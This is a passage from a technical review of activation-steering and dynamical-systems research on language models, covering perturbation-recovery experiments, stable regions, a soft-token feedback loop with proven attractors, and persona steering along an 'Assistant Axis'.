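Another problem is that cosine distance can shrink while the straight-line distance between points stays the same. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle, so their cosine distance is 1. If a layer adds (10, 0) to both, they become (11, 0) and (10, 1), and their cosine distance drops to 0.005, while the straight-line distance is still 1.41. A large component common to all texts would have this effect on every pair of documents, and the very small distances in the table above are consistent with such a component. Chytas and Singh also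 used cosine similarity to choose their layers.

Vasilenko accepts much of this and claims that documents with the same meaning occupy a smaller region, which the paper calls a geometric claim rather than a dynamical one. The data support that claim. Some other work uses the word "attractor" more freely. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Li, 2025) reports a mean "attractor clustering quality" of 0.517 over 1,080 runs. This is a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of points divides into groups. It depends only on where the points lie, not on the order in which the model visited them. An attractor is defined by where states go next, so testing for one requires pushing the state and checking whether it returns.

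### States that return after a push

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrowed the method of *Transformer Dynamics* from neuroscience, where researchers disturb a population of neurons and watch whether its activity recovers. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention step and each MLP, 64 stages across 32 layers, and found the two directions along which it varies most. They then gave the model one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's state with a point from a grid in the plane of those two directions and let the remaining layers run. They call this replacement teleporting.

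After pushes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states moved back towards the undisturbed path. After a push at layer 0, they often ended up far from it, and pushes at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. We can learn little from the failure to recover at layer 31, since almost no layers were left to correct the push, but the failure at layer 0 is more informative because the whole model was still available to correct it.

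They cautiously describe "attractor-like" dynamics and a "pseudo-attractor", and concede that teleporting may not resemble how a model responds to subtler changes. The method is also limited because a point in the plane fixes only two numbers out of 4,096, and the procedure sets the rest to the model's average. This removes nearly everything specific to the prompt, so a return in those two coordinates doesn't show that the model recovered what it had been computing.

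It is also unclear what restores the state after a push. At every layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, so if a push changes only some positions, the others keep supplying the original content. That input would return the state to its path, so Khona and Fiete's warning about outside inputs applies here too.

### Is the push shrinking, or the stream growing?

Growth in activation size could explain many apparent recoveries. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grow steadily larger from layer to layer. A push that stays the same size therefore shrinks relative to the activations around it, even if nothing corrects it.

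Suppose a push of length 6 is added at a right angle to the existing stream, and every later layer passes it on unchanged. The cosine similarity between the pushed and unpushed streams is 0.71 when the unpushed stream has length 6, 0.98 when it has grown to 30, and 0.995 when it has grown to 60. On a plot, this rise looks like a smooth return to the original path, although no layer has counteracted the push. Normalisation does weaken the push once it is small compared with the stream.

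An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by measuring, in absolute units, how much of the push remains along its own direction. In the example, that number would stay at 6 throughout. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues made this measurement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). They added vectors for concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal" and compared the stream with and without the addition. Cosine similarity returned towards 1, as growth alone would predict. But the projection of the difference onto the injected direction also fell, roughly exponentially, over the later layers. Growth cannot reduce that projection, so some layers must have added a component in the opposite direction.

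The forgetful rule from the previous section would produce this kind of decay, with layers in place of time steps. If each layer cancels a tenth of the remaining push, about 12% of the original is left after 20 layers.

A push can still have an effect after its direction fades, because layers can convert the push into something else. Two further measurements by Hahami and colleagues suggest that this happens. The model saw five sentences and had to identify the one that had received a push of strength 6 at layer 2.

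In layer 3, the final token's attention already increased most toward the disturbed sentence, for all 32 attention heads and in every trial. In the last dozen layers, this happened 37% of the time on average across heads, compared with 20% by chance. The answer developed more gradually in the final token's stream. The experimenters tracked it with the logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. The correct sentence scored highest in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

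So information about the push grew clearer at the final token over much of the range in which the push was fading along its own direction. Hahami and colleagues describe the decay as the network "actively" attenuating disturbances, and it apparently does so in the injected direction. But cosine similarity and a single projection don't determine whether the total disturbance shrank, because that depends on the full length of the difference between the two streams, in all directions.

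Hahami and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on which layer receives the push. Llama picked the right sentence out of ten 88% of the time after a push at layer 2, but did no better than chance after pushes at layer 11 or later. They attribute this to the model needing ten to fifteen layers to turn a disturbance into an answer, while the disturbance keeps decaying.

### Plateaus and their edges

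A different group of experiments varied the size of the push and watched the far end of the model. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's state after the first layer for each, A and B, and then ran the first prompt with its state replaced by

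A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. Here α is a position on the line between the two prompts, not a steering strength.

The output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere along the line, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate throughout. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Untrained models had none. The edges of the regions grew sharper with more training and, among models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with size. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

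A flat stretch followed by a jump means that the layers respond differently to small and large pushes. A growing stream can't explain this pattern, because growth shrinks every push by the same factor, and a graph of effect against push size would then be a straight line.

Whether an input lies in a basin of attraction depends on what happens when the output goes back in as the next input, which never happens within one forward pass. The fact that everything in such a region leads to about the same output is therefore not enough to call it a basin. An ordinary classifier also maps many inputs to one output, and even the function tanh(10x) turns 0.3 and 0.9 into almost the same number.

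Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked which pushes the layers suppress. They started from the common assumption that a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions, where a feature is a property such as "this text is in French". The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a small false signal to others. To compute with these features, the model would have to remove the false signals while leaving real features alone. The theory therefore predicts that the model will resist a push in an arbitrary direction more than a push along a feature.

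They tested this at layer 2, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, so that size didn't affect the comparison, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. They increased the angle until the effect crossed a threshold, which marks the edge of the plateau. Their candidate features included 33 directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and particular languages, each computed as the difference between two averages, as steering vectors usually are.

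For each pair of directions they also rotated the state towards mixtures of the two. If x₁ and x₂ are the pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone, a mixture with parts x and y breaks it roughly when

(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/x₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters once each direction has been rescaled, so a mixture of directions works as well as a single one. With a very large p, the plateau lasts until one part of the mixture is nearly large enough to end it alone. The median p was 2.30 for the concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for averages of arbitrary differences between texts, which are computed in a similar way to the concept directions but have no shared concept. For the concept directions, the value stayed above 2 in all six models tested.

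The difference is consistent but small. Under the formula, an equal mixture of two concept directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one. That factor is 1 at p = 2 and about 1.05 at p = 2.3, so the mixture needs about 5% more push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think this understates the effect, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12 to 15% more push. There, p fell towards 2 as they turned the directions away from the true features.

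They don't claim to have settled what plateaus are. Plateaus might reflect broad basins of attraction in the activation space, or a mechanism that returns unusual states to the model's normal range without distinguishing individual features. Whichever is right, a vector built from a contrast between two kinds of text seems to meet less resistance than an arbitrary push. A model may therefore recover less well from a persona vector than its recovery from random disturbances or teleported states suggests.

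### Adding a vector and then taking it out

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) removes a push partway through the forward pass, which none of these other experiments did. An added vector stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so one addition acts on the later layers like a constant push. Subtracting the same vector at a later layer removes the push but keeps whatever the layers in between computed in response to it. If those layers have turned the push into a state that persists without it, such as a settled intention to translate into Spanish, the effect should survive the subtraction. If the effect disappears, it still depended on the vector.

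Shih and colleagues' vectors represent tasks rather than personas. Each prompt gives ten worked examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. A scrambled version pairs the same answers with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The researchers identified the attention heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer and averaged those outputs over 45 intact prompts. Adding the resulting vector once, at the last token of a scrambled prompt, makes the model favour the correct answer again.

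They built eight such vectors for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from four word tasks. Seven per model had a clear effect. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector a few layers later eliminated the task-specific effect. Subtracting it at later layers worked just as well until late in the network, where much of the effect first survived at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 and layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32.

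By then, comparison vectors unrelated to the task were also changing the answer after the same treatment. This began at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. So even the late survival is poor evidence of a task state, because a push that lasts almost to the top layer may simply have changed the answer by the time it ends.

In the previous section's terms, these vectors behaved like the constant push b in x′ = 0.8x + b, not like a push that flips a switch. Llama and Qwen had many layers to settle into the new task, but the effect still ended when the push stopped.

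This test could miss a task state that had formed, because subtracting the whole vector cancels the push exactly only if the whole vector is still there. If earlier layers have already removed 60% of it, the subtraction leaves a push in the opposite direction, 60% as strong as the original, which could hide the task state. The decay that Hahami and colleagues measured makes this possible. Subtracting only the part still present along the original direction would avoid the problem. Shih and colleagues claim only that the effect kept depending on the added vector, and say that the experiment doesn't identify how later layers use it.

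### How large an effective push is

In one task per model, Shih and colleagues compared the steering vector with the model's natural change in state, measured as the difference between the last token's state on an intact prompt and on its scrambled counterpart. This difference had a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.80 and 20.22.

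Each intervention was scored by how far it shifted the model's preference towards the correct answer. The reference for comparison was a much larger intervention, which overwrote the last token's state with the intact prompt's state at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the correct answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen, share of yardstick | Llama, share of yardstick |
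|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector cut to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Intact prompt's state, at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Random vector, as long as the steering vector | 18% | −32% |

Even inserting the correct state at a single layer had almost no effect. The earlier tokens still held the scrambled examples, and later layers still attended to them. Only overriding the state at every remaining layer reliably overcame their influence. A push of natural size may also be too small to move the state off the plateau around its original value, though Shih and colleagues didn't test for such a plateau.

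The length of a vector doesn't fully explain its effect. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made performance worse. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task scored 67%, more than the vector built for the right one. Swapping the answer labels gave another sign that the vectors don't supply an abstract task. When the prompt reversed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, the unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment (Qwen in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%), but the effect of steering did not reverse.

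These ratios may not carry over to personas. Feng and colleagues made replies far more careless with a vector no longer than the average difference between careless and careful replies. But they added the vector at every token of the reply, whereas Shih and colleagues pushed only one token, so the rest of the context could counteract the push. Repeating a push may matter more than its size, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them gives only weak evidence for this.

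### An edited state that the model goes on using

Shih and colleagues also built a case where an internal edit does act as a state. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight positions and write down its position after each move. Part of a position is easy to read off the list of moves. The rest is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it.

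The experimenters flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at layer 12, on the token where the model had just written it, and left the written token unchanged. The edit touched at most 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. If the model computes from this representation, its next position should be the result of applying the coming move to the edited value. This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the coming move, the next position usually changed to match. A vector that merely favoured one answer could not produce this effect.

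The effect of editing the bit depended on training. The bit was just as easy to read from the activations of the untrained model and of a model trained to give only the final position, but editing it in those models had no systematic effect on what came next. The main result also held in a second model family, Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

Steering with a task-style vector built for the same model produced the intended next position in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the direct edit. But only 6 to 13% of that vector's squared length lay in the dimensions that hold the state. Someone who saw only the answers would have had little reason to think the two interventions worked differently.

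The edit also affected later positions. When the model wrote its own sequence of positions under the second set of rules, about 86% of runs followed the edited branch at each of the next three positions, and 85% gave the final answer that the edit implied. The effect was weaker under the first set, where 72% of final answers followed the edit.

The edit's effect persists here without an attractor. Each move maps the eight positions to eight distinct positions, so two runs that differ in one bit stay different after any number of moves, and nothing pulls either run back. A second edit would flip the bit again, just as a second push moves x′ = x + b to a new level. The effect also didn't have to stay in the activations for long, because one step after the edit the model had written the altered position into its own text, where the model could read it at every later step.

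## A steered language model computed as an exact feedback loop

Testing for an attractor requires feeding a model's output back in as its next input. Jones built a loop that does this without the random sampling and growing transcript of ordinary generation. This lets a computer locate the steered model's attractors precisely and, in three cases, prove that they exist.

### One step of the loop

The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a residual stream of 896 numbers. It reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, which tells it that it is talking with another AI. One extra position follows the prompt, and the vector x at that position is the whole state of the loop. Each step has four parts:

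1. The model reads the prompt and then x, which takes the place of a token's embedding (the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token).
2. At layer 12, the program adds the steering vector αv to the residual stream at every position, including the prompt's.
3. The model converts its final hidden state h at the last position into a score for each token. The program divides the scores by a temperature T and turns them into probabilities p.
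4. Instead of drawing a token, the program averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by p. The average becomes the new x.

In symbols, if eₜ is the embedding of token t and W turns h into scores,

x′ = F(x) = Σₜ pₜeₜ, where p = softmax(W h(x)/T)

Suppose the model gives " it" probability 0.6 and " there" probability 0.4, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The next input is the weighted average, (0.6, 0.4), which is not the embedding of any word. *Soft Thinking* (2025) proposed this kind of feedback as a way for models to reason without committing to one word at a time. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) calls the probabilities a soft token and the averaged embedding a soft input. Soft Thinking adds each average to the context, whereas Jones's loop overwrites the previous one.

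Because of the overwriting, the loop keeps no transcript. For a given α, the prompt's cached keys and values are also the same at every step, so any lasting effect of steering must be stored in x.

### How a small difference grows or shrinks

Take two copies of the loop whose states differ slightly. One step multiplies the difference by the derivative of F,

DF = (1/T) · C · J

J is the network's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in h for a small change in x. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under p. C is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings, because a small change in the scores then moves the average embedding a long way. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The inverse temperature 1/T scales the whole product. This form applies to models that use the same embedding table for input and output, as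 Qwen2.5-0.5B does. With separate tables, C becomes the covariance between the input and output embeddings.

The steering vector has no term of its own here because it adds the same constant to both copies. It still changes the hidden states, and so affects which tokens compete (through C) and how the later layers respond (through J).

A loop with two tokens shows how this can remove an attractor. The tokens have embeddings +1 and −1, T = 1, and h = 2x + b replaces the transformer, where b is the push. The loop is then x′ = tanh(2x + b), the switch from the section on attractor theory, with J always 2 and C equal to 1 − x′². As b grows, the negative resting state moves to where C is larger, so small disturbances shrink more slowly. Each step reduces a disturbance to 17% of its size without a push, but only to 48% at b = 0.4. At the switch's threshold, b = 0.533, the disturbance stays at 100%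 of its size and the resting state disappears.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, derived almost the same equation for a blend of two tokens in a real model:

u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2)

u runs from −1 (all one token) to +1 (all the other). L measures how differently the model continues after each of the two tokens, and b is the preference that both continuations share. With b = 0 and L fixed below 2, every blend moves towards an even split. When L is fixed above 2, even the slightest imbalance grows until one token dominates. The switch above, without its push, is the case L = 4. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, over 1,000 test items, L stayed mostly above 2 and b was much smaller.

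So these models usually lie on the side where a loop can have two resting states. But Backour used no steering, and L and b kept changing as the context grew, so the result doesn't show that either state would last. The calculation also blended the scores directly, which leaves out what the network does to a blend. That effect is also large. When asked the colour of a vector made of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", the models gave an answer that was 99.5% red over six such triples, rather than the mixed answer one would expect.

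### Very hot, very cold, and without a network

At a high enough temperature the loop has no memory of its start. Let d be the largest distance between any two token embeddings and g(α) the most that the steered network can stretch a small difference. Jones proves that every step shrinks every distance when

T > d² g(α)/4

The loop then has one resting state and reaches it from any starting point. If T is above this threshold both with and without steering, a temporary push has no lasting effect, as in x′ = 0.8x + b.

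This guarantee holds only at temperatures too high to be practical. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is at least 2,700 at every steering strength Jones sampled, and at that temperature the model would choose among its tokens almost evenly. The highest temperature at which the unsteered loop was chaotic was about 1.9. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst possible stretching at every step. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves a much tighter result for a simpler loop that replaces the transformer with a fixed matrix. This loop has a single resting state, which it reaches from any starting point, as long as the inverse temperature times the matrix's gain stays below 2. With two options, extra resting states can appear as soon as the product passes 2, and the outcome then depends on where the loop starts.

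Very low temperatures also rule out most chaos. One token has nearly all the probability, so C vanishes faster than 1/T grows, except where two tokens almost tie. In the zero-temperature limit, the loop feeds back the embedding of the most probable token. The vocabulary is finite, so the loop must eventually repeat. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9, a range that includes the common setting of 1.

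The transformer itself is also necessary. If h = x, so that the network passes its input straight through, the loop becomes the modern Hopfield update with the whole vocabulary as its stored patterns. Its energy V then obeys

V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ½‖x′ − x‖²

Every move lowers the energy by at least half the square of the move's length. A cycle would have to return to its starting energy, so cycles are impossible. The energy also has a lower limit, so the moves must shrink to zero. Every repeating text and every chaotic run in Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore depends on the network between input and output. This argument applies only when the input and output share an embedding table. With separate tables, two tokens can alternate forever without any network if each token's output vector points at the other's input embedding.

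### Repeating text and chaos

Jones's main scan covers 512 × 512 combinations of steering strength and temperature. The steering vector points towards philosophical text. Its strength, α, is its length as a share of the residual stream's average length, and runs from 0.0625 to 0.0775. For each combination, the program discarded the first 300 steps and then measured how fast a tiny difference grew over the next 300. It labelled the combination chaotic if the difference grew on average and the state never repeated. This happened in 30% of combinations, and most of the others ended in cycles. In one cycle, the most probable tokens were a blank line, "The" and "existence", over and over.

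Jones chose this window after looking at earlier scans, so the 30% figure comes from an unusually active region. Over a much wider range, with α from −0.12 to 0.12, about 7% of cells were chaotic. Three random directions of the same length made 7.6 to 12.5% of that range chaotic, against 6.8% for the philosophy vector, so the vector's philosophical content doesn't explain the chaos. The direction did affect which texts the loop repeated. Eleven of fourteen dense models (models that use all their weights for every token) became chaotic at some temperatures without steering.

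Most of the extra growth under steering came from the competition between tokens. In chaotic cells, the last stage of the loop, from h to the new x, stretched small relative differences about 13 times more per step than in nearly unsteered cells at the same temperature. The transformer's stretching hardly changed. The evidence for this pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model with separate embedding tables.

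Periodic runs recover from small disturbances, while chaotic runs amplify them. Jones ran 384 cells twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects how the last digits are rounded. The most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic cells but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Of 192 cells labelled chaotic in one sample, 49 eventually settled into a cycle or lost the chaos Jones had measured earlier. The slowest change across two samples took 97,500 steps. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Gilpin, 2026) reports long transients in reasoning models too, where the state lingers near almost correct solutions.

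### Two texts at the same setting

Starting every cell from the same x shows only one attractor per cell. To look for others, Jones recomputed the region on a grid of 49,152 cells, once from the usual start, three times from other starts, and four times in sweeps that began each cell from the final state of its neighbour. Two families of loops appeared, one that begins with a blank line and "The" and one that repeats phrases built on "is". Both were present in 9,675 cells, about a fifth of the grid.

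At α = 0.0642 and a temperature of about 0.70, for example, the usual start leads to "The existence" repeated on new lines, while a start taken from the other family leads to "is it is it". The system is bistable, since the weights, prompt, steering vector, strength and temperature are identical and x alone determines the outcome.

In a simulation, a very slow drift or a rounding error could in principle look like an attractor. Jones ruled this out at one nearby setting, α = 0.06468, with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value and carries the ranges through every layer. If the loop's rule maps a small enough region into itself in the right way, the region must contain exactly one cycle. The calculation proved that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle both exist at this setting, that each attracts nearby states, and that they produce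 the text "is it" and "The existence". A separate proof covers an eight-step cycle at another setting.

These are theorems about the full 24-layer model with its stored weights, but they guarantee a return to the two-step cycle only from starting states within 2⁻⁶⁸¹ of it in every coordinate. The simulations suggest far larger basins, but nobody has proved how far they extend or which one contains the usual starting state. Jones has no such proof for any chaotic attractor.

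### How an attractor disappears

The "is it" cycle disappears in the same way as the switch's resting state, through a merger that mathematicians call a fold. At a temperature of about 0.77, it merges with an unstable two-step cycle at α = 0.06279827, and neither cycle exists beyond that strength.

The loop still slows down when it passes the place where the cycle used to be. If v is the position along the one direction that matters near the fold, and ε is how far α has gone past it, two steps of the loop (one lap of the old cycle) change v to approximately

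v′ = v + 4.83ε + 25.4v²

Jones calculated both coefficients from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to any run. When v and ε are both small, v hardly moves. Crossing a channel around the vanished cycle then takes many laps, and more of them the closer α is to the fold:

| Steering strength beyond the fold | Laps forecast | Laps measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 144 | 144 |
| 0.00001 | 71 | 71 |
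| 0.00003 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 14 |

So a loop can produce nearly the same text for almost 300 steps even when no attractor holds it there. Someone who watched the loop for only 100 steps would probably call the text stable.

Jones then wrote down forecasts for 48 passages at four new folds before running them. The version of the formula that treats the motion as continuous came within one lap of the measurement in 42 cases. For the first 24 passages, it was the backup forecast and got all of them right, while the main forecast, which counted whole laps, missed once. For the other 24, the continuous version was the main forecast and got 18 right. All six of its misses came from one fold, where the loop crossed the channel 3 to 5% faster than predicted. Getting 42 of 48 right is good accuracy for a formula with one variable in a system of 896, although the formula needs the location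 of the fold and does not predict where the loop goes next.

### Sweeping the steering strength

The four sweeps resemble the up-and-down test for hysteresis. Each cell began from its neighbour's final state, so the outcome could depend on history, with a sweep carrying one family of text into settings where the usual start leads to the other. But Jones used the sweeps to find hidden attractors, and does not report a sweep up and back down that measures the two thresholds.

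Other results cover most of such a run. At a temperature of 0.70, the "The existence" loop becomes chaotic as α rises, until at α = 0.065278 it settles into the "is it" cycle. Jones started from a state in that cycle at 0.0655 and lowered α to 0.0642. The loop kept producing "is it", although the usual start at 0.0642 leads to "The existence". Reducing the push by 2% therefore didn't undo the change. The evidence for the upward half is weaker, because a jump in a scan from one fixed start can also occur when that start crosses into another basin.

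A second case, at nearly the same temperature, has the full geometry of hysteresis. As α increases, one six-step cycle remains attracting until it vanishes in a fold at α = 0.072992. Another cycle vanishes in a fold at 0.072793 as α decreases. Both cycles attract between 0.072907 and 0.072992. If the loop jumped from the first cycle to the second at the upper fold, it would stay on the second as α decreased, until the lower fold. However, the gap between the folds is less than 0.3% of the steering strength, and near this region both cycles produce the same six tokens, so the hysteresis would not be visible in the text.

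Jones concludes only that "history dependence should be expected near boundaries", which the evidence supports. Showing lock-in would require turning the steering off, which none of these comparisons does. A simple test would be to run the loop until it outputs "is it", set α to zero, and compare it with a loop that was never steered.

Training can produce a loop that holds its state after an input ends. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained very small networks that apply one transformer block repeatedly. The networks had to decide whether a number was positive or negative and, in some trials, keep that decision after the number was withdrawn. In one set of ten networks, all perfectly accurate, five had a fold at which strong enough contrary evidence erased the old decision. In one other network, the old decision survived every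 strength tested. Three had only one stable state but still passed the task, perhaps because their states decayed slowly. A correct answer after the input ends therefore does not prove that a network has a second attractor.

### From the soft loop to ordinary replies

Jones also tested how sampling affects the slow passage near a fold, by drawing tokens at each step and averaging their embeddings. The nearly periodic stretches lasted an average of 120 steps in the exact loop, 10.5 with 64 draws per step, and 7.8 with eight. With a single draw they became rare. The finest structure in these scans, including the narrow hysteresis gap, would probably disappear under sampling. The broader division into two families might remain, but these measurements don't test that.

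The loop's behavior also depends on how many previous tokens the model reads. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at a third of the temperatures tested when it read only its last soft token, and at more than four-fifths when it read its last 8 or 16. Even these longer windows had a fixed length, unlike an ordinary transcript, which keeps growing.

Most of the detailed work also uses one small model and one prompt. Jones found chaos in Qwen2.5-0.5B under all 22 prompts and starting conditions tested, and in models with up to 72 billion parameters. But changing the prompt changed where the chaos appeared. The chaotic cells for each of the other prompts overlapped those for the original by only 1 to 37%, so a steering strength that is well inside one attractor for one prompt could produce chaos for another.

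The attractors are very different from personas. "Is it is it" expresses no character, and a careless or nervous character can appear in thousands of different sentences. If a persona is an attractor at all, it is probably more like a bounded region in which the text keeps changing than like a cycle. The text also does not reliably reveal the state. In 65 of 182 chaotic cells from one scan, the most probable tokens repeated perfectly for 2,000 steps while the probabilities behind them never repeated. A trait score based on the words would miss this difference.

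Some of this behaviour may come from the way Jones connected output to input rather than from language models themselves. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite a ring of tokens, each from its neighbours, and measured a sharp phase transition to three decimal places. The transition came from the set-up. The model was filling the ring with line breaks, and adding one start-of-text token cut their share from 74% to 24%. Vera Zúñiga recommends changing the model while keeping the set-up fixed, then changing the set-up while keeping the model fixed, to see which results change.

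By that test, the averaged feedback may explain much of why Jones's loop is chaotic at all, since chaos appeared even when the whole prompt was one random vector. But the averaged feedback doesn't always produce chaos. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, settled down where smaller dense models of the same family were chaotic. Which texts attract the loop, and at what steering strength, depends much more on the model and the prompt.

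## Steering every token of one reply: strength and recovery while the push stays on

Ordinary generation, unlike Jones's loop, keeps everything the model writes, so a persistent push acts on a growing text. Most steering experiments cover only a single reply. They show how behaviour depends on the strength of the push, and sometimes that a model recovers while the push is still on, but not what effects remain after the push stops.

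### From assistant to mystic

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, including a jester, a ghost and a consultant, and averaged each model's activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the model's average activation during its default replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play in general towards the default Assistant.

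To test steering the models away from the Assistant, the experimenters chose 50 roles, such as lawyer, debugger and researcher, that the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. Each role had four system prompts, and each prompt came with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations in total. They added the steering vector at a middle layer for every token, and a separate language model sorted the replies by who seemed to be speaking.

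A moderate push made all three models more likely to speak as someone other than an AI, but the kind of character differed by model. Qwen 3 32B tended to become a human with a birthplace and years of experience, Gemma 2 27B preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama 3.3 70B split evenly between the two. When Qwen was asked for its name in the role of a debugger, it answered "Qwen" without steering. Under steering it became "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer", and under stronger steering it called itself C-17 and wrote, "I pray to the god of the code". A strong push made Llama and Gemma write the same kind of mystical, theatrical prose.

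### Why different prompts end in one style

Lu and colleagues added the same vector to the engineer, planner and moderator personas, which by itself makes their states more alike. The fact that all three start to speak of tapestries and the cosmos is therefore not enough to show that different starting points have led to one attractor. The vector makes up more of each state as the push grows, and later layers receive a normalised copy of the state, so a strong enough push gives them almost the same input for every prompt.

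The same thing happens to word choice. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly. If p(z) is the unsteered probability of the next token z, their assumptions imply that steering at strength α makes it proportional to

p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) measures how strongly the token goes with the trait. It is the average log probability of z after texts that show the trait, minus the average after texts that don't. Suppose a reply is about to complete the sentence "I am a…", and the values of M for "model", "engineer" and "cosmos" are 0, 2 and 3:

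| Steering strength | "model" | "engineer" | "cosmos" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

"Engineer" rises and then falls, while "cosmos" keeps rising. A prompt that started at 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% would also reach 86% "cosmos", though only at a strength of about 8. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token rises and then falls this way, and that only the tokens with the highest M remain likely under a very strong push. Their theory unrealistically assumes that each concept has its own separate set of words, but they found the predicted patterns in tests on eleven language models. So different prompts can converge on one vocabulary without any feedback from one token to the next.

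The mystical content probably comes from the vector itself. Bards, ghosts, prophets and hermits lie at the opposite end of the axis from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, towards the Assistant end. These models then mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often when they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering away from the Assistant should therefore add such themes.

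The experiment could not have detected an attractor, because every reply began from a fresh prompt and the vector stayed on until the end. The results therefore don't rule one out.

### How much of the effect is damage

Alternatively, a strong push may take the activations outside the range that later layers can handle, causing the model to malfunction and write mystical prose. Steering can move activations out of their normal range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved surface to a model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along this surface moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, produced answer patterns far from the usual ones.

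Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. A limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, so their states are isolated points and even a tiny push would miss them all. The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered state lies from the nearest natural one, or whether later layers can still process it properly.

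The mystical replies suggest that those layers still work at these strengths. The judge model had a separate category for nonsense, and the published mystical samples change in style but keep to their assigned roles and subjects. Gemma, playing a statistician, wrote of "the bitter tang of a Type II error", and "Type II error" is a real statistical term.

Stronger pushes do cause damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as judged coherence fell. Standard tests can miss this damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most half a percentage point for five of six traits, even at strengths where the model's prose had become incoherent.

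Izawa and colleagues traced much of the damage to where the vector enters the model. They suspected that steering the residual stream also amplifies material unrelated to the persona, so they looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the persona vector. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits, including humour, flattery and malice. They call these Style Modulation Heads.

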